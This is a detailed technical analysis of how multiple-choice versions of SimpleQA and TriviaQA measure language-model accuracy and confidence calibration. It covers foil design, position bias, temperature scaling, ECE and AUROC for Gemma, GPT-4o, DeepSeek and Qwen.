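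In 2026, Kumaran and colleagues published the full answering prompt and named the three foil types, but they did not include the prompt that Gemma received, define the types or report any check of the results. Their only example, the Rosenblatt question, has a person as its answer. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and it is not obvious what a dissimilar or unrelated foil for a date would be. Kumaran and colleagues also did not explain how they chose their 2,000 questions from the 4,326 available. Their dataset and code are public, so other researchers can examine the foils.

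Kumaran also gives the layout of the answering prompt, but says only that each correct answer is paired with three wrong options. The question counts for the models that answer without reasoning don't add up, because the paper describes a 2,000-question version divided into 1,000 questions for calibration and 2,000 for testing, with no overlap. If the two sets did overlap, the reported calibration would look better than it should, but only slightly, because a single fitted number can't adapt much to particular questions.

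### Foils that are also correct

A foil might be a second right answer. SimpleQA makes this less likely because it requires every question to have exactly one answer. If Sugeno alone received the award in 2010, any other person's name is wrong, so Gemma can write a valid foil without information about the award.

The protection fails when the original question is faulty, as OpenAI estimates about 3% are. If reputable sources give different dates, a model asked for a plausible wrong date could easily produce the other date. The protection can also fail when the answer is a number. The reference answer for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and a foil of 2,110,000 would be well within the margin that SimpleQA Verified accepts as correct. Someone who remembered "about 2.11 million" would know the fact well but still have to guess between the two.

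Foils that are also correct make a model look more overconfident than it is, as faulty answer keys do, but the effect is probably small. If 3% of questions had a second correct option and a model chose it half the time, its measured accuracy would fall by 1.5 percentage points and its measured overconfidence would rise by the same amount.

Some of these errors would be easy to find with the test Kuhn and colleagues built to decide whether two free-form responses mean the same thing. Using it to compare each foil with the correct answer would detect foils that only reword that answer, but finding a rival date from another source would require searching the sources.

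### Options that give the answer away

A model can also identify the correct option by how it is written. In SimpleQA, human trainers wrote the correct answers, while a language model wrote the foils. If the correct answer were "14 March 1962" and the foils were "1958", "1971" and "1983", the full date would stand out. A model could learn to pick the most specific option and score well without knowing any dates.

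TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, had a problem of this kind. It came out in 2021 mainly as a free-form test, with several correct and incorrect reference answers for each question. Many of these answers were paraphrases of one another, which helped with grading because a model might word the same claim in different ways. A multiple-choice version then reused these answers, pairing one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones.

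This did little harm under the original scoring method, which computed the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the others. But it became common to show the model all the options together and ask it to choose one. The researcher Alex Turner pointed out that a model could then look for the odd one out. If three options are versions of the same misconception, none of them is likely to be correct, because at most one option can be.

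The developers repaired the test by reducing each question to one correct and one incorrect option. They picked the incorrect option by hand to express the relevant misconception, and matched it to the correct one in length and format where they could.

The developers also compared models on the old and new versions. If the extra options had been giving away answers, capable models should have done better on the old version. Nearly all models did better on the new one, so the developers concluded that past results were probably valid. They still recommended the new version, since future models might exploit the flaw.

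That comparison is reassuring but not very sensitive, because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options, 68% with five and 67% with six. Clues in the old version would have to add more than 12 percentage points before the model scored higher on it than on the new one. The result therefore rules out a large effect on most models, but not a smaller one.

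The 2025 SimpleQA conversion seems safe from the odd-one-out strategy, at least in the published example, because all the options look alike. In the 2026 conversion, only one foil is designed to resemble the correct answer, so the correct answer always belongs to the most similar pair. Someone who saw the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate without the question could guess that the answer is one of the two Japanese names.

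It is unclear whether any model uses this pattern. The TruthfulQA result suggests that models don't necessarily exploit such clues. A simple check would be to show a model the options without the question. If it chose the correct one much more than 25% of the time, the options would contain clues to the answer. None of the three Google DeepMind papers reports this check.

Clues of this kind raise accuracy but don't necessarily cause overconfidence. A well-calibrated model that narrowed the choice to two names and knew nothing more would give each a probability of 0.5 and be right half the time. Comparing its accuracy with a free-form score could mislead, however, because some of the improvement would come from eliminating options.

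### Foils written by a relative of the tested model

Gemma 3 12B wrote the wrong options for the 2025 study and then answered the questions. It got 40.5% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In the 2026 study, Kumaran and colleagues tested the larger Gemma 3 27B and three models from other developers.

Models in one family probably share many mistaken associations, since their developer trains them in similar ways. Gemma 3 27B may therefore be more likely than GPT-4o to choose a wrong name that Gemma 3 12B treats as plausible. This would lower Gemma 3 27B's accuracy and, if it chose those wrong options confidently, make it look more overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect when models judged their own free-form answers.

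The bias could also go the other way. The wording of Gemma's foils might be familiar to a Gemma model, making the human-written option stand out. This seems less likely with short names and dates, which vary little in style.

Gemma 3 27B had the lowest accuracy of the four models in 2026, but this is weak evidence that the foils put it at a disadvantage, because it is a fairly small model and may know fewer facts. Having GPT-4o write a second set of foils for the same questions would test this, by showing whether the gap between the models changed. GPT-4o has a different disadvantage, because OpenAI chose questions that its own models had trouble answering. Both the foils and the questions could therefore bias a direct comparison of Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o on this test.

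### Preference for a position or digit

A model may favor the second option, or the digit 2, regardless of the option's content. Because confidence is the probability of a digit, such a preference directly affects the measured confidence.

Suppose a model has no information about who won the award, so all four names are equally likely, but a bias toward the digit 2 makes it three times as probable as each of the other digits. The model will then give 2 a probability of 0.5 and the rest one-sixth each. If this happens on many questions and the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, the model's top choice will be right 25% of the time at 50% confidence. The model will look overconfident by 25 percentage points, entirely because of the format.

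Reordering the options can remove this effect. If the researcher asks the question four times, so that each name appears once in each position, every name gets an average probability of (0.5 + 3 × 1/6)/4, or 0.25. That is what the model would have given without the preference. Kumaran and colleagues used only one order per question to measure confidence, so any preference still affects their figures.

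They did reorder the options when scoring how difficult each question was. They ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times at a sampling temperature of 0.8, using a random seed to set the order of the options. The difficulty score is the share of those runs in which GPT-4o was right, so a higher score means an easier question. They note that accuracy and confidence varied systematically with the order, because the probability of a digit depends partly on position and wording. They don't report how large the effect was or which positions GPT-4o chose more often.

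The published summary of the scores allows a rough estimate of how much the answers varied. The mean score was 0.66, close to GPT-4o's accuracy in the single main run, and the standard deviation was 0.32. With *R* runs per question, mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the chance that two runs on the same question differ in whether the answer is right is

$$\frac{2R}{R-1}\bigl[m(1-m)-s^2\bigr]=\frac{40}{19}\,(0.224-0.102)\approx 0.26.$$

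So if GPT-4o answered a typical question twice, with the options randomly reshuffled, it had about a one-in-four chance of being right once and wrong once. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the exercise with Gemma 3 27B and got a mean of 0.565 and a standard deviation of 0.291, which gives a chance of about one in three.

These figures are upper limits on the effect of order, because random sampling would cause some variation even if the options stayed in place. Running the same questions 20 times in a fixed order would show how much. Even so, the variation makes one run in one order a noisy measure of whether a model knows a particular fact. Averages over 1,000 questions are much more stable, since lucky and unlucky orders tend to cancel out. But overconfidence caused by a digit preference doesn't cancel out, because whenever the preference determines the answer, it also raises the model's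 confidence in that answer.

A question's difficulty score depends partly on its foils, which stayed the same in all 20 runs. A question about an obscure award can therefore get an easy score if two of its foils are absurd, although Kumaran and colleagues describe the scores as a measure of "intrinsic hardness". The scores also depend on the model. Even with identical options, a question that is easy for GPT-4o is often hard for Gemma, and vice versa. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.44, and chance variation over 20 runs is too small to explain much of the disagreement.

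## What similar, dissimilar and unrelated foils do to accuracy and confidence

A model can get a four-option question right without knowing the answer, and how often it does so depends on the foils. A simple formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers. On the other questions, it rules out any option that is obviously wrong and guesses evenly among the *m* options that remain, one of which is correct. Its accuracy *a* is then

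$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

If all four options are plausible, *m* is 4 and 25% of guesses are right. Always rejecting the unrelated foil lowers *m* to 3 and raises the share of right guesses to 33%. Always rejecting the dissimilar foil as well lowers *m* to 2 and raises the share to 50%.

Easy foils help weak models most, because weak models guess more often. The table below uses the free-form SimpleQA scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o as values of *k*.

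| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form questions (measured) | 8.6% | 38.2% | 29.6 points |
| Four plausible options (predicted) | 31.5% | 53.7% | 22.2 points |
| Three plausible options (predicted) | 39.1% | 58.8% | 19.7 points |
| Two plausible options (predicted) | 54.3% | 69.1% | 14.8 points |

The difference between the models is half as large with two plausible options as it was on free-form questions. A four-option test with weak foils therefore makes models look more alike than they are.

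### Applying the formula to GPT-4o

In the 2026 SimpleQA conversion, Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the correct option on 63.7% of 1,000 questions. Solving the formula for *m* gives

$$m = \frac{1-k}{a-k} = \frac{0.618}{0.255} \approx 2.4$$

Chance variation in a sample of 1,000 could move the 63.7% by about three points either way, so *m* could be anywhere from 2.2 to 2.7. It also doesn't have to match the number of options left on any actual question. A model left with two options on half of its guesses and three on the other half would have almost the same accuracy.

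The formula counts every correct choice beyond the 38.2% as a lucky guess, but some of them were probably not luck, since a model may recognize a name that it couldn't produce. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4o always rejected the unrelated foil and rejected the dissimilar one about half the time.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this with human memory, where recall and recognition are partly separate abilities. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judge whether each answer was right, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, although the model received no new information. Random sampling doesn't explain the gain, because the model always chose its most probable token. The model evidently had access to some answers it didn't give at first. But recognition may not fully explain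 the gain either, because the first answers had to be short and the second ones often contained reasoning.

To allow for recognition, let *r* be the share of unrecalled answers that the model recognizes when it sees them:

$$a = k + (1-k)\left[r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right]$$

Several explanations fit GPT-4o's accuracy of 63.7%. The model could have found all four options plausible and recognized 22% of the answers it couldn't recall, or it could have rejected every unrelated foil and recognized 12%. We can't tell from accuracy alone which is closer to the truth, so the estimate of 2.4 plausible options is only illustrative.

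If GPT-4o had always narrowed the choice to the correct answer and the similar foil, and then guessed evenly, the formula shows it would have scored 69.1% even without recognizing anything. It scored lower, so either it sometimes chose a dissimilar or unrelated foil, or it chose the similar foil over the correct answer more often than even guessing would. The second possibility is quite plausible on SimpleQA, because the question writers kept only questions that an OpenAI model had answered incorrectly. A model with a firm false belief will choose the foil that matches that belief, if there is one, rather than guess evenly.

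The value of *k* also depends on the foils. In the two-option latitude task from 2025, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% to 77.9% when the wrong latitude was closer to the correct one. With *m* fixed at 2, the formula gives a *k* of 86% for the easier version and 56% for the harder one. GPT-4o presumably knew as much geography in both cases, but the closer foil required more precise knowledge. Similarly, a model that remembers only that the Rosenblatt Award went to a Japanese engineer can rule out Linus Pauling but not Kazuo Tanaka.

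The two SimpleQA conversions show how easily the effect of foils could be mistaken for a difference in ability. In the 2025 version, where all the foils were meant to be plausible, Gemma 3 12B scored 40.5%. Setting *m* to 4 gives a *k* of about 21%. If *m* were 2.4, as the formula suggests for GPT-4o on the 2026 version, a model with the same *k* would score 53%. Gemma 3 27B scored 55.1% on that version. The easier foils could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two Gemma models, although the larger one probably does know more. Kumaran and colleagues also sampled the 2025 answers at a temperature of 1, which lowers accuracy when the model picks an option to which it assigns a lower probability.

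### The ceiling on overconfidence

Average confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence, its excess over accuracy, cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. For a model that follows the guessing formula, this limit is

$$1-a = (1-k)\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Every foil that a model can reject lowers *m*, and therefore the maximum overconfidence that the test can detect. The next table uses an invented average confidence of 0.90 for GPT-4o in every version of the task, but the free-form and measured accuracies are real.

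| Task | Accuracy | Highest possible overconfidence | Overconfidence at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form questions | 38.2% | 61.8 points | 51.8 points |
| Four plausible options (predicted) | 53.7% | 46.3 points | 36.3 points |
| Three plausible options (predicted) | 58.8% | 41.2 points | 31.2 points |
| 2026 conversion (measured accuracy) | 63.7% | 36.3 points | 26.3 points |
| Two plausible options (predicted) | 69.1% | 30.9 points | 20.9 points |

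Overconfidence falls by half from the free-form questions to the 2026 conversion because accuracy rises while confidence stays the same. The smaller figure in the last column therefore doesn't mean that the options made the model more cautious.

A confidence of 0.90 implies that 10% of answers are wrong. The model's actual error rate is 61.8% on the free-form questions, about six times as high, and 36.3% with the 2026 options, between three and four times as high. The model is badly overconfident in both cases, but with the options it correctly answers many of the questions it had been overconfident about.

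The same limit applies to the part of the ECE that comes from overconfidence. Overconfidence could contribute at most 0.363 to the ECE of a model that got 63.7% of the questions right. GPT-4o's raw ECE on the converted questions was 0.257, about 70% of that maximum. GPT-4.1's P(True) had an ECE of 0.547 on free-form questions, but much of the difference between the two figures could come from the lower maximum on the converted questions.

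Lucky guesses also limit how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Imagine an ideal model that has high confidence in every answer it knows and the same low confidence in every guess. On free-form questions, where we can suppose that its guesses are all wrong, its AUROC is 1. With options, a lucky guess only ties with an unlucky one, and the AUROC counts a tie as half. If *k* is 38.2% and *m* is 2.4, then of every 63.7 right answers, 38.2 are known and 25.5 are lucky. The AUROC is therefore

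$$\frac{38.2 + 25.5/2}{63.7} \approx 0.80.$$

A four-option AUROC of 0.80 could thus come from a model whose confidence scores perfectly separate known answers from guesses. A higher value would suggest that some of the apparent guesses involve recognition or partial knowledge.

### What easier foils do to confidence itself

Confidence probably changes with the foils. A model's probabilities for the four digits sum to at most 1, so when an absurd foil replaces a plausible one, the plausible foil's probability goes to the other options.

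Suppose a model has no real information about a question but still favors one option over each plausible rival by odds of 3 to 1. With three plausible rivals, its confidence is 3/6, or 0.50. With two it is 3/5, or 0.60, and with one it is 3/4, or 0.75. Its confidence rises by half even though the odds over each rival stay the same, while its accuracy rises from 25% to 50% because there are fewer plausible options. The table compares this model with one that favors its choice by 99 to 1, also without good reason.

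| Plausible options | Accuracy | Confidence at 3 to 1 | Overconfidence | Confidence at 99 to 1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 25 points | 0.97 | 72 points |
| 3 | 33% | 0.60 | 27 points | 0.98 | 65 points |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 25 points | 0.99 | 49 points |

As the foils get easier, the mildly biased model's confidence and accuracy rise together, so its overconfidence barely changes. The other model is already nearly certain, so its confidence can barely rise as its accuracy improves, and its overconfidence falls by 23 points. Easy foils therefore make the most overconfident models look better calibrated than they are, at least on questions where they are guessing.

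The calculation assumes that replacing one foil doesn't change the odds between the other options. This may not hold for real models, which read all the options before answering. For example, seeing Golden Gate in the list might make a model treat the question as easy and favor one of the names more strongly.

### Which foils the models chose

In the 2026 conversion, wrong choices fell most often on the similar foil, less often on the dissimilar one and least often on the unrelated one, as one would expect if Gemma 3 12B wrote the foils as instructed. Kumaran and colleagues do not state the percentages, so the similar foil could have drawn anywhere from just over a third of the errors to nearly all of them.

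GPT-4o sometimes chose dissimilar foils. When the researchers told it to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, raising the threshold made errors on both similar and dissimilar foils less frequent among the questions it answered. The errors on dissimilar foils count against the idea that GPT-4o always narrowed the choice to the correct answer and the similar foil. Its score of 63.7% had already made that idea doubtful.

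The 2026 design cannot show how each type of foil affects confidence, because every question contains all three. When GPT-4o has low confidence in the correct answer, the similar foil may be unusually plausible, the dissimilar foil may be more plausible than intended, or the model may have no information about the subject. Comparing the model's probabilities for the three foils would show which one competes most with the correct answer, but not how confident the model would have been without that foil.

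Comparing the 2025 and 2026 conversions doesn't isolate the effect of the foils either, because the models, prompts, sampling settings and methods of calibrating confidence also differ.

### Checking one foil at a time

Kumaran and colleagues did vary the type of foil separately, in an experiment on 1,929 TriviaQA questions. They had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each question. Hard foils were plausible and close in meaning to the correct answer, easy foils were related to the topic but clearly wrong, and unrelated foils came from a different domain. Hard and easy foils correspond roughly to the similar and dissimilar foils in the SimpleQA conversion.

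The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B one answer at a time, labelled as "the candidate's answer", and asked it to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. They also asked it to rate its confidence in the answer on a scale of ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and then asked it for the correct answer. For comparison, they had it check its own earlier answers to the same questions.

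| Answer shown | Wrong answers accepted | Error detection (*d′*) | Mean stated confidence | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own answer | 59% | 1.78 | not given | not given |
| Hard foil | 31% | 2.57 | 0.31 | 75% |
| Easy foil | 11% | 3.07 | 0.12 | 93% |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | 0.06 | 99% |

The measure *d′* comes from signal detection theory and describes how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart. It takes the share of right answers that the model accepts, *H*, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts, *F*, converts each to a position on the standard normal curve, and subtracts:

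$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A value of 0 means the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For hard foils, *H* is about 98% and *F* is 31%, which gives roughly 2.05 + 0.50 = 2.55, close to the published 2.57.

The acceptance rates are a better guide than *d′* here. Nearly all the answers in the foil conditions are wrong, so it is unclear which right answers the values of *H* are based on. The published figures for unrelated foils also don't quite agree, since the *d′* of 5.08 and the measure of bias imply that Gemma accepted about 1% of these foils rather than the published 2%.

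Stated confidence followed the same order. Almost every foil is wrong, so nearly all confidence in foils is overconfidence. Gemma was overconfident by up to 31 points on hard foils and by about 6 on unrelated ones. Those 6 points may not reflect any real doubt that the unrelated foils were wrong. The lowest confidence class covers probabilities from 0 to 0.1, and if the researchers scored it at its midpoint, as they did in the SimpleQA study, no answer could get less than 0.05, or 5 points.

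Gemma accepted its own wrong answers almost twice as often as hard foils. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards answers that the model produced itself. But Gemma's own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, whereas it saw a hard foil for every question, including the many it could answer. Foils are much easier to reject when the model knows the correct answer. A fairer comparison would use only the questions Gemma answered wrongly, and might show a smaller gap.

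When Gemma replaced a foil with another answer, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of foil. When it replaced its own wrong answers in the larger experiment, only about a third of the replacements were right. The high rate for foils mostly shows that Gemma went back to answers it already knew. Its final accuracy in the foil conditions was 75% to 83%, close to the 75.5% it scored on the full set before seeing any foils.

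These numbers also suggest that some hard foils were correct. Gemma changed 75% of the hard foils, and at most 89% of those changes were right, so correct changes account for a final accuracy of at most 67%. Its actual final accuracy was 75%, so it must also have kept some foils that the grader, GPT-4o, marked as correct. This is consistent with the published scores, which counted up to 8% of the foils in a condition as correct. GPT-4o therefore seems to have marked as correct about one in twelve of the hard foils it had written itself.

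The problem is probably less common in the SimpleQA conversion, because of SimpleQA's stricter rule that each question must have only one correct answer.

The acceptance rates allow a guess at the missing percentages for SimpleQA. If wrong choices among four options followed the same proportions, 31 to 11 to 2, about 70% of errors would fall on similar foils, 25% on dissimilar ones and 5% on unrelated ones. This fits the reported order, but it assumes that figures from one model and question set apply to another, and that figures for checking single answers apply to choosing among several. A model choosing from a list may reject a plausible foil because the correct answer seems more plausible, a comparison it cannot make when shown the foil alone.

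SimpleQA questions are also harder than TriviaQA questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found signs that models are more likely to accept a claim in the prompt when they have little information about the subject, so Gemma would probably accept more foils of every type on SimpleQA.

The experiment measured only stated confidence, so it doesn't show how each type of foil affects raw confidence. A direct test would ask each SimpleQA question once each with three similar, three dissimilar and three unrelated foils, and compare the probability of the chosen digit. The guessing formula predicts that accuracy would be lowest with similar foils, and any recognition would raise accuracy above the predicted level. With three unrelated foils, almost any model should score close to 100%, so it could hardly be overconfident.

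### Confidence before and after the options

Another result from the SimpleQA study is relevant to whether a model's confidence on four-option questions reflects its knowledge of the fact or the particular options listed. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the question, before any options appeared, and at the colon after "Answer", just before the model replied. They then trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to predict how confident the model would be in its chosen option.

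At the colon, the probes explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence in a later middle layer and 74% in the final layer. They also explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence. At the end of the question, they explained no variance in either measure, and their predictions were slightly worse than giving every question the average confidence. The researchers conclude that the confidence signal emerges when the model processes the options.

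Part of this failure was unavoidable, because the probes had to predict Gemma's confidence in a choice among options it had not yet seen, and a question about an obscure award can be easy or hard depending on the names listed. But if confidence depended mostly on whether Gemma knew who had won the award, the activations at the end of the question should have predicted it at least partly. The failure therefore suggests that four-option confidence depends heavily on the foils, or on how they compare with the correct answer.

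The control does not rule out that Gemma encoded some information about its own knowledge before the options appeared. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form or at an earlier token, such as one in the name of the award. Activations at the end of the question also predicted somewhat better than chance whether Gemma would decline the question when it was later allowed to, with an AUROC of about 0.6 after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence.

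Neither the subject of a question nor the amount written about it predicts much about how hard its four-option version will be, either. Kumaran and colleagues scored each question by how closely it matched the text of Wikipedia articles found by searching for it, a rough sign of how accessible the information is. This score correlated at only 0.03 with how often GPT-4o got the four-option version right over 20 runs. They also summarized the meaning of each question in ten numbers, none of which had a correlation above 0.17 with GPT-4o's success rate. The Wikipedia score is crude, since the search found nothing usable for 320 of the 1,000 questions and the researchers used only the first 500 characters of each article.

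## How overconfident four models were on the converted questions

In the first phase of the 2026 SimpleQA study, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 converted questions with no way to decline. They took each model's raw confidence from the probability it assigned to the digit it chose. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to rate its confidence using one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They counted each class as the midpoint of its range, so stated confidence can't go above 0.95.

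| Model | Accuracy | ECE, raw confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrated confidence | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 0.388 | 0.241 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 0.290 | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

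Gemma clearly had the lowest accuracy. The other three are too close to rank, since chance can move each figure by about three points, and DeepSeek may have scored higher because it wrote at length before answering. Raw confidence was far from accuracy for all four models. Temperature scaling removed more than half of the calibration error for every model, and about nine-tenths for Gemma.

### How confident the models were on average

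The table doesn't give average raw confidence, but accuracy and ECE together set an upper limit on it. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, because the ECE adds up the same differences after making them all positive:

$$\overline{\text{conf}}-\text{acc}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\bigl|\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr|=\text{ECE}$$

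Average confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. The next table compares each raw ECE with the maximum possible overconfidence, 1 minus accuracy.

| Model | Highest possible average raw confidence | Raw ECE | Ceiling on overconfidence | ECE as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.9% | 0.388 | 0.449 | 86% |
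| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 0.257 | 0.363 | 71% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.323 | 75% |
| Qwen 80B | 94.8% | 0.290 | 0.342 | 85% |

The true averages are probably close to these limits, since nearly all of the error seems to have been overconfidence, judging by the scaling temperatures below. If so, someone who took Gemma's confidence literally would expect about 6% of its answers to be wrong, but 45% were.

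The limits on average confidence differ by only about five percentage points, while the accuracies differ by almost 13. The comparison is clearest between Gemma and Qwen. Gemma's raw ECE is 0.098 higher and its accuracy is 0.107 lower, so the two models could have had almost the same average confidence. Gemma seems to have been more overconfident mainly because it got more questions wrong without its average confidence being any lower.

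### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the correction that Kumaran and colleagues used, comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks made fewer errors than older ones but had worse-calibrated probabilities, and that this simple method was often the best remedy. Temperature scaling is still a standard baseline. For example, *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) proposes a different correction and compares it mainly with temperature scaling.

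A model computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number, the scaling temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A scaling temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher values shrink the differences between the logits and bring the four probabilities closer together, until each option has almost 25%. Values below 1 push the most likely option towards 100%. The same option stays most likely at every temperature, so, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, the correction doesn't affect accuracy.

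Suppose that GPT-4o, whose scaling temperature was 4.1, gives 99% to one option and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other three. The odds in favor of its choice are then 0.99 to 0.0033, or 297 to 1, against each rival. Dividing the logits by 4.1 raises these odds to the power 1/4.1, which brings them down to about 4 to 1:

$$\frac{297^{1/4.1}}{297^{1/4.1}+3}\approx\frac{4.01}{7.01}\approx 0.57$$

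GPT-4o's 99% therefore becomes a calibrated confidence of about 57%. The table shows the same calculation for all four models, with the remainder split equally.

| Model | Scaling temperature | 90% becomes | 99% becomes | 99.99% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 39% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 43% | 57% | 80% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 27% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 40% | 52% | 73% |

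For each model, Kumaran and colleagues found the scaling temperature that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 separate calibration questions. A temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence, because lowering the model's confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. All four temperatures are well above 1, so the raw ECEs must come mostly from overconfidence.

A model's scaling temperature is a poor guide to how overconfident it is. DeepSeek had by far the highest temperature, 29.3, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to the model being "very overconfident" before calibration, but it also had the lowest raw ECE of the four. If a model is right two-thirds of the time, confidences of 99.99% and 99.999999% are both too high by about 33 points, but the second needs a much higher temperature to bring it down to two-thirds.

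DeepSeek's probabilities must often have been extreme in this way. To come out at 68%, the model's accuracy, an answer would need raw odds of about 10<sup>23</sup> to 1 over each rival. One likely reason is that DeepSeek often discussed the options before it wrote the digit. The API may also have contributed, because such services often return probabilities only for the most likely tokens, and filling in a tiny value for a missing digit would also make the probabilities extreme.

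### How much error remained

Even a perfectly calibrated model would not get an ECE of zero on 1,000 questions. If its answers fell evenly into ten bins of 100, accuracy in each bin would typically differ from average confidence by three or four percentage points by chance, giving an ECE between 0.03 and 0.04. Gemma's 0.033 and GPT-4o's 0.037 are therefore about what a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of this size.

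Qwen's 0.079 and DeepSeek's 0.107 are too high for chance to explain. One fitted number can't correct a model that needs a large reduction at some confidence levels and a small one at others. This limit is clearer in the 2025 study, where Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on about 40,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. The model still had an ECE of 0.09 at its best scaling temperature, and chance has almost no influence with that many questions.

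The Google DeepMind results may also look slightly better than they should because the studies fit the temperature by minimizing the ECE, the same measure they report. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* instead describes fitting it by maximizing the likelihood of held-out data, a measure that penalizes every confident error.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The AUROC measures discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC for calibrated confidence, at 0.746. Even an ideal version of GPT-4o would score only a little higher, about 0.80, because of lucky guesses. Gemma's AUROC was much lower, at 0.631.

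Kumaran and colleagues emphasize a different statistic in the main text, so these figures are easy to overlook. They grouped answers into bins 0.05 wide and correlated each bin's confidence with its error rate. The correlation was −0.97 for both GPT-4o and Gemma, −0.93 for DeepSeek and −0.83 for Qwen. Averaging within bins hides how much right and wrong answers overlap in confidence, so a model can have a correlation near −1 without reliably telling them apart. For example, if error rates fell steadily from 60% to 30% as confidence rose, the correlation would be almost −1, even though every bin contained many right and wrong answers.

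Temperature scaling is guaranteed to leave the AUROC unchanged only when there are two options. With four, the scaled confidence also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options, so scaling can change which of two answers ranks higher. Kumaran and colleagues omit the AUROC of raw confidence from their table on the grounds that scaling does not change it.

Suppose GPT-4o gives 90% to its answer to one question and splits the rest equally among the other three options. On another question, it gives 88% to its answer, almost 12% to a second option and 0.0001% to each of the other two. Scaling with a temperature of 4.1 lowers the 90% to 43% and the 88% to 59%. The second answer now ranks above the first because two of the other options on its question had almost no probability before scaling.

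The published correlations suggest that scaling did reverse the order of some answers. Spearman correlation depends only on rank, so if scaling had preserved the order, raw and calibrated confidence would have the same Spearman correlation with stated confidence. Across the four models, that correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.47 for raw confidence and from 0.23 to 0.51 for calibrated confidence. The difference is small, and the AUROC of raw confidence is probably close to that of calibrated confidence, but the two needn't be identical.

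### Stated confidence and isotonic calibration

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than raw confidence for three of the four models. The exception was GPT-4o, with an ECE of 0.266 for stated confidence and 0.257 for raw confidence. Stated confidence has an advantage partly because its highest option, "Almost certain", is scored at 0.95. Gemma's stated overconfidence therefore could not exceed 0.399, while its raw overconfidence could reach 0.449.

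It is also less clear that these errors are all overconfidence. There is no fitted temperature here to show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident, and a model that is right on two-thirds of the questions could report confidence well below its accuracy. Overconfidence is the likelier explanation, because models overstated their confidence on the free-form version of SimpleQA. But an ECE of 0.187 for Qwen doesn't prove that its ratings were 18.7 points too high on average.

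Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.533 to 0.604, compared with 0.631 to 0.746 for calibrated confidence. Gemma's 0.533 is barely distinguishable from chance on a sample of this size. The ten classes may partly explain the low scores, because two answers in the same class count as a tie. But a finer scale doesn't seem to help much. In the 2026 follow-up, Kumaran also asked four models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC of these ratings ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 across the converted SimpleQA questions and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers.

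As a check, Kumaran and colleagues corrected the stated confidences with isotonic calibration. This method replaces each class's midpoint with the share of answers in that class that were right on the calibration questions. If 70% of "Almost certain" answers were right, for instance, 0.95 would become 0.70. The corrected values can't fall as stated confidence rises, so when a higher class was right less often than a lower one, the method merges the two.

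| Model | Stated ECE before | Stated ECE after isotonic calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 |
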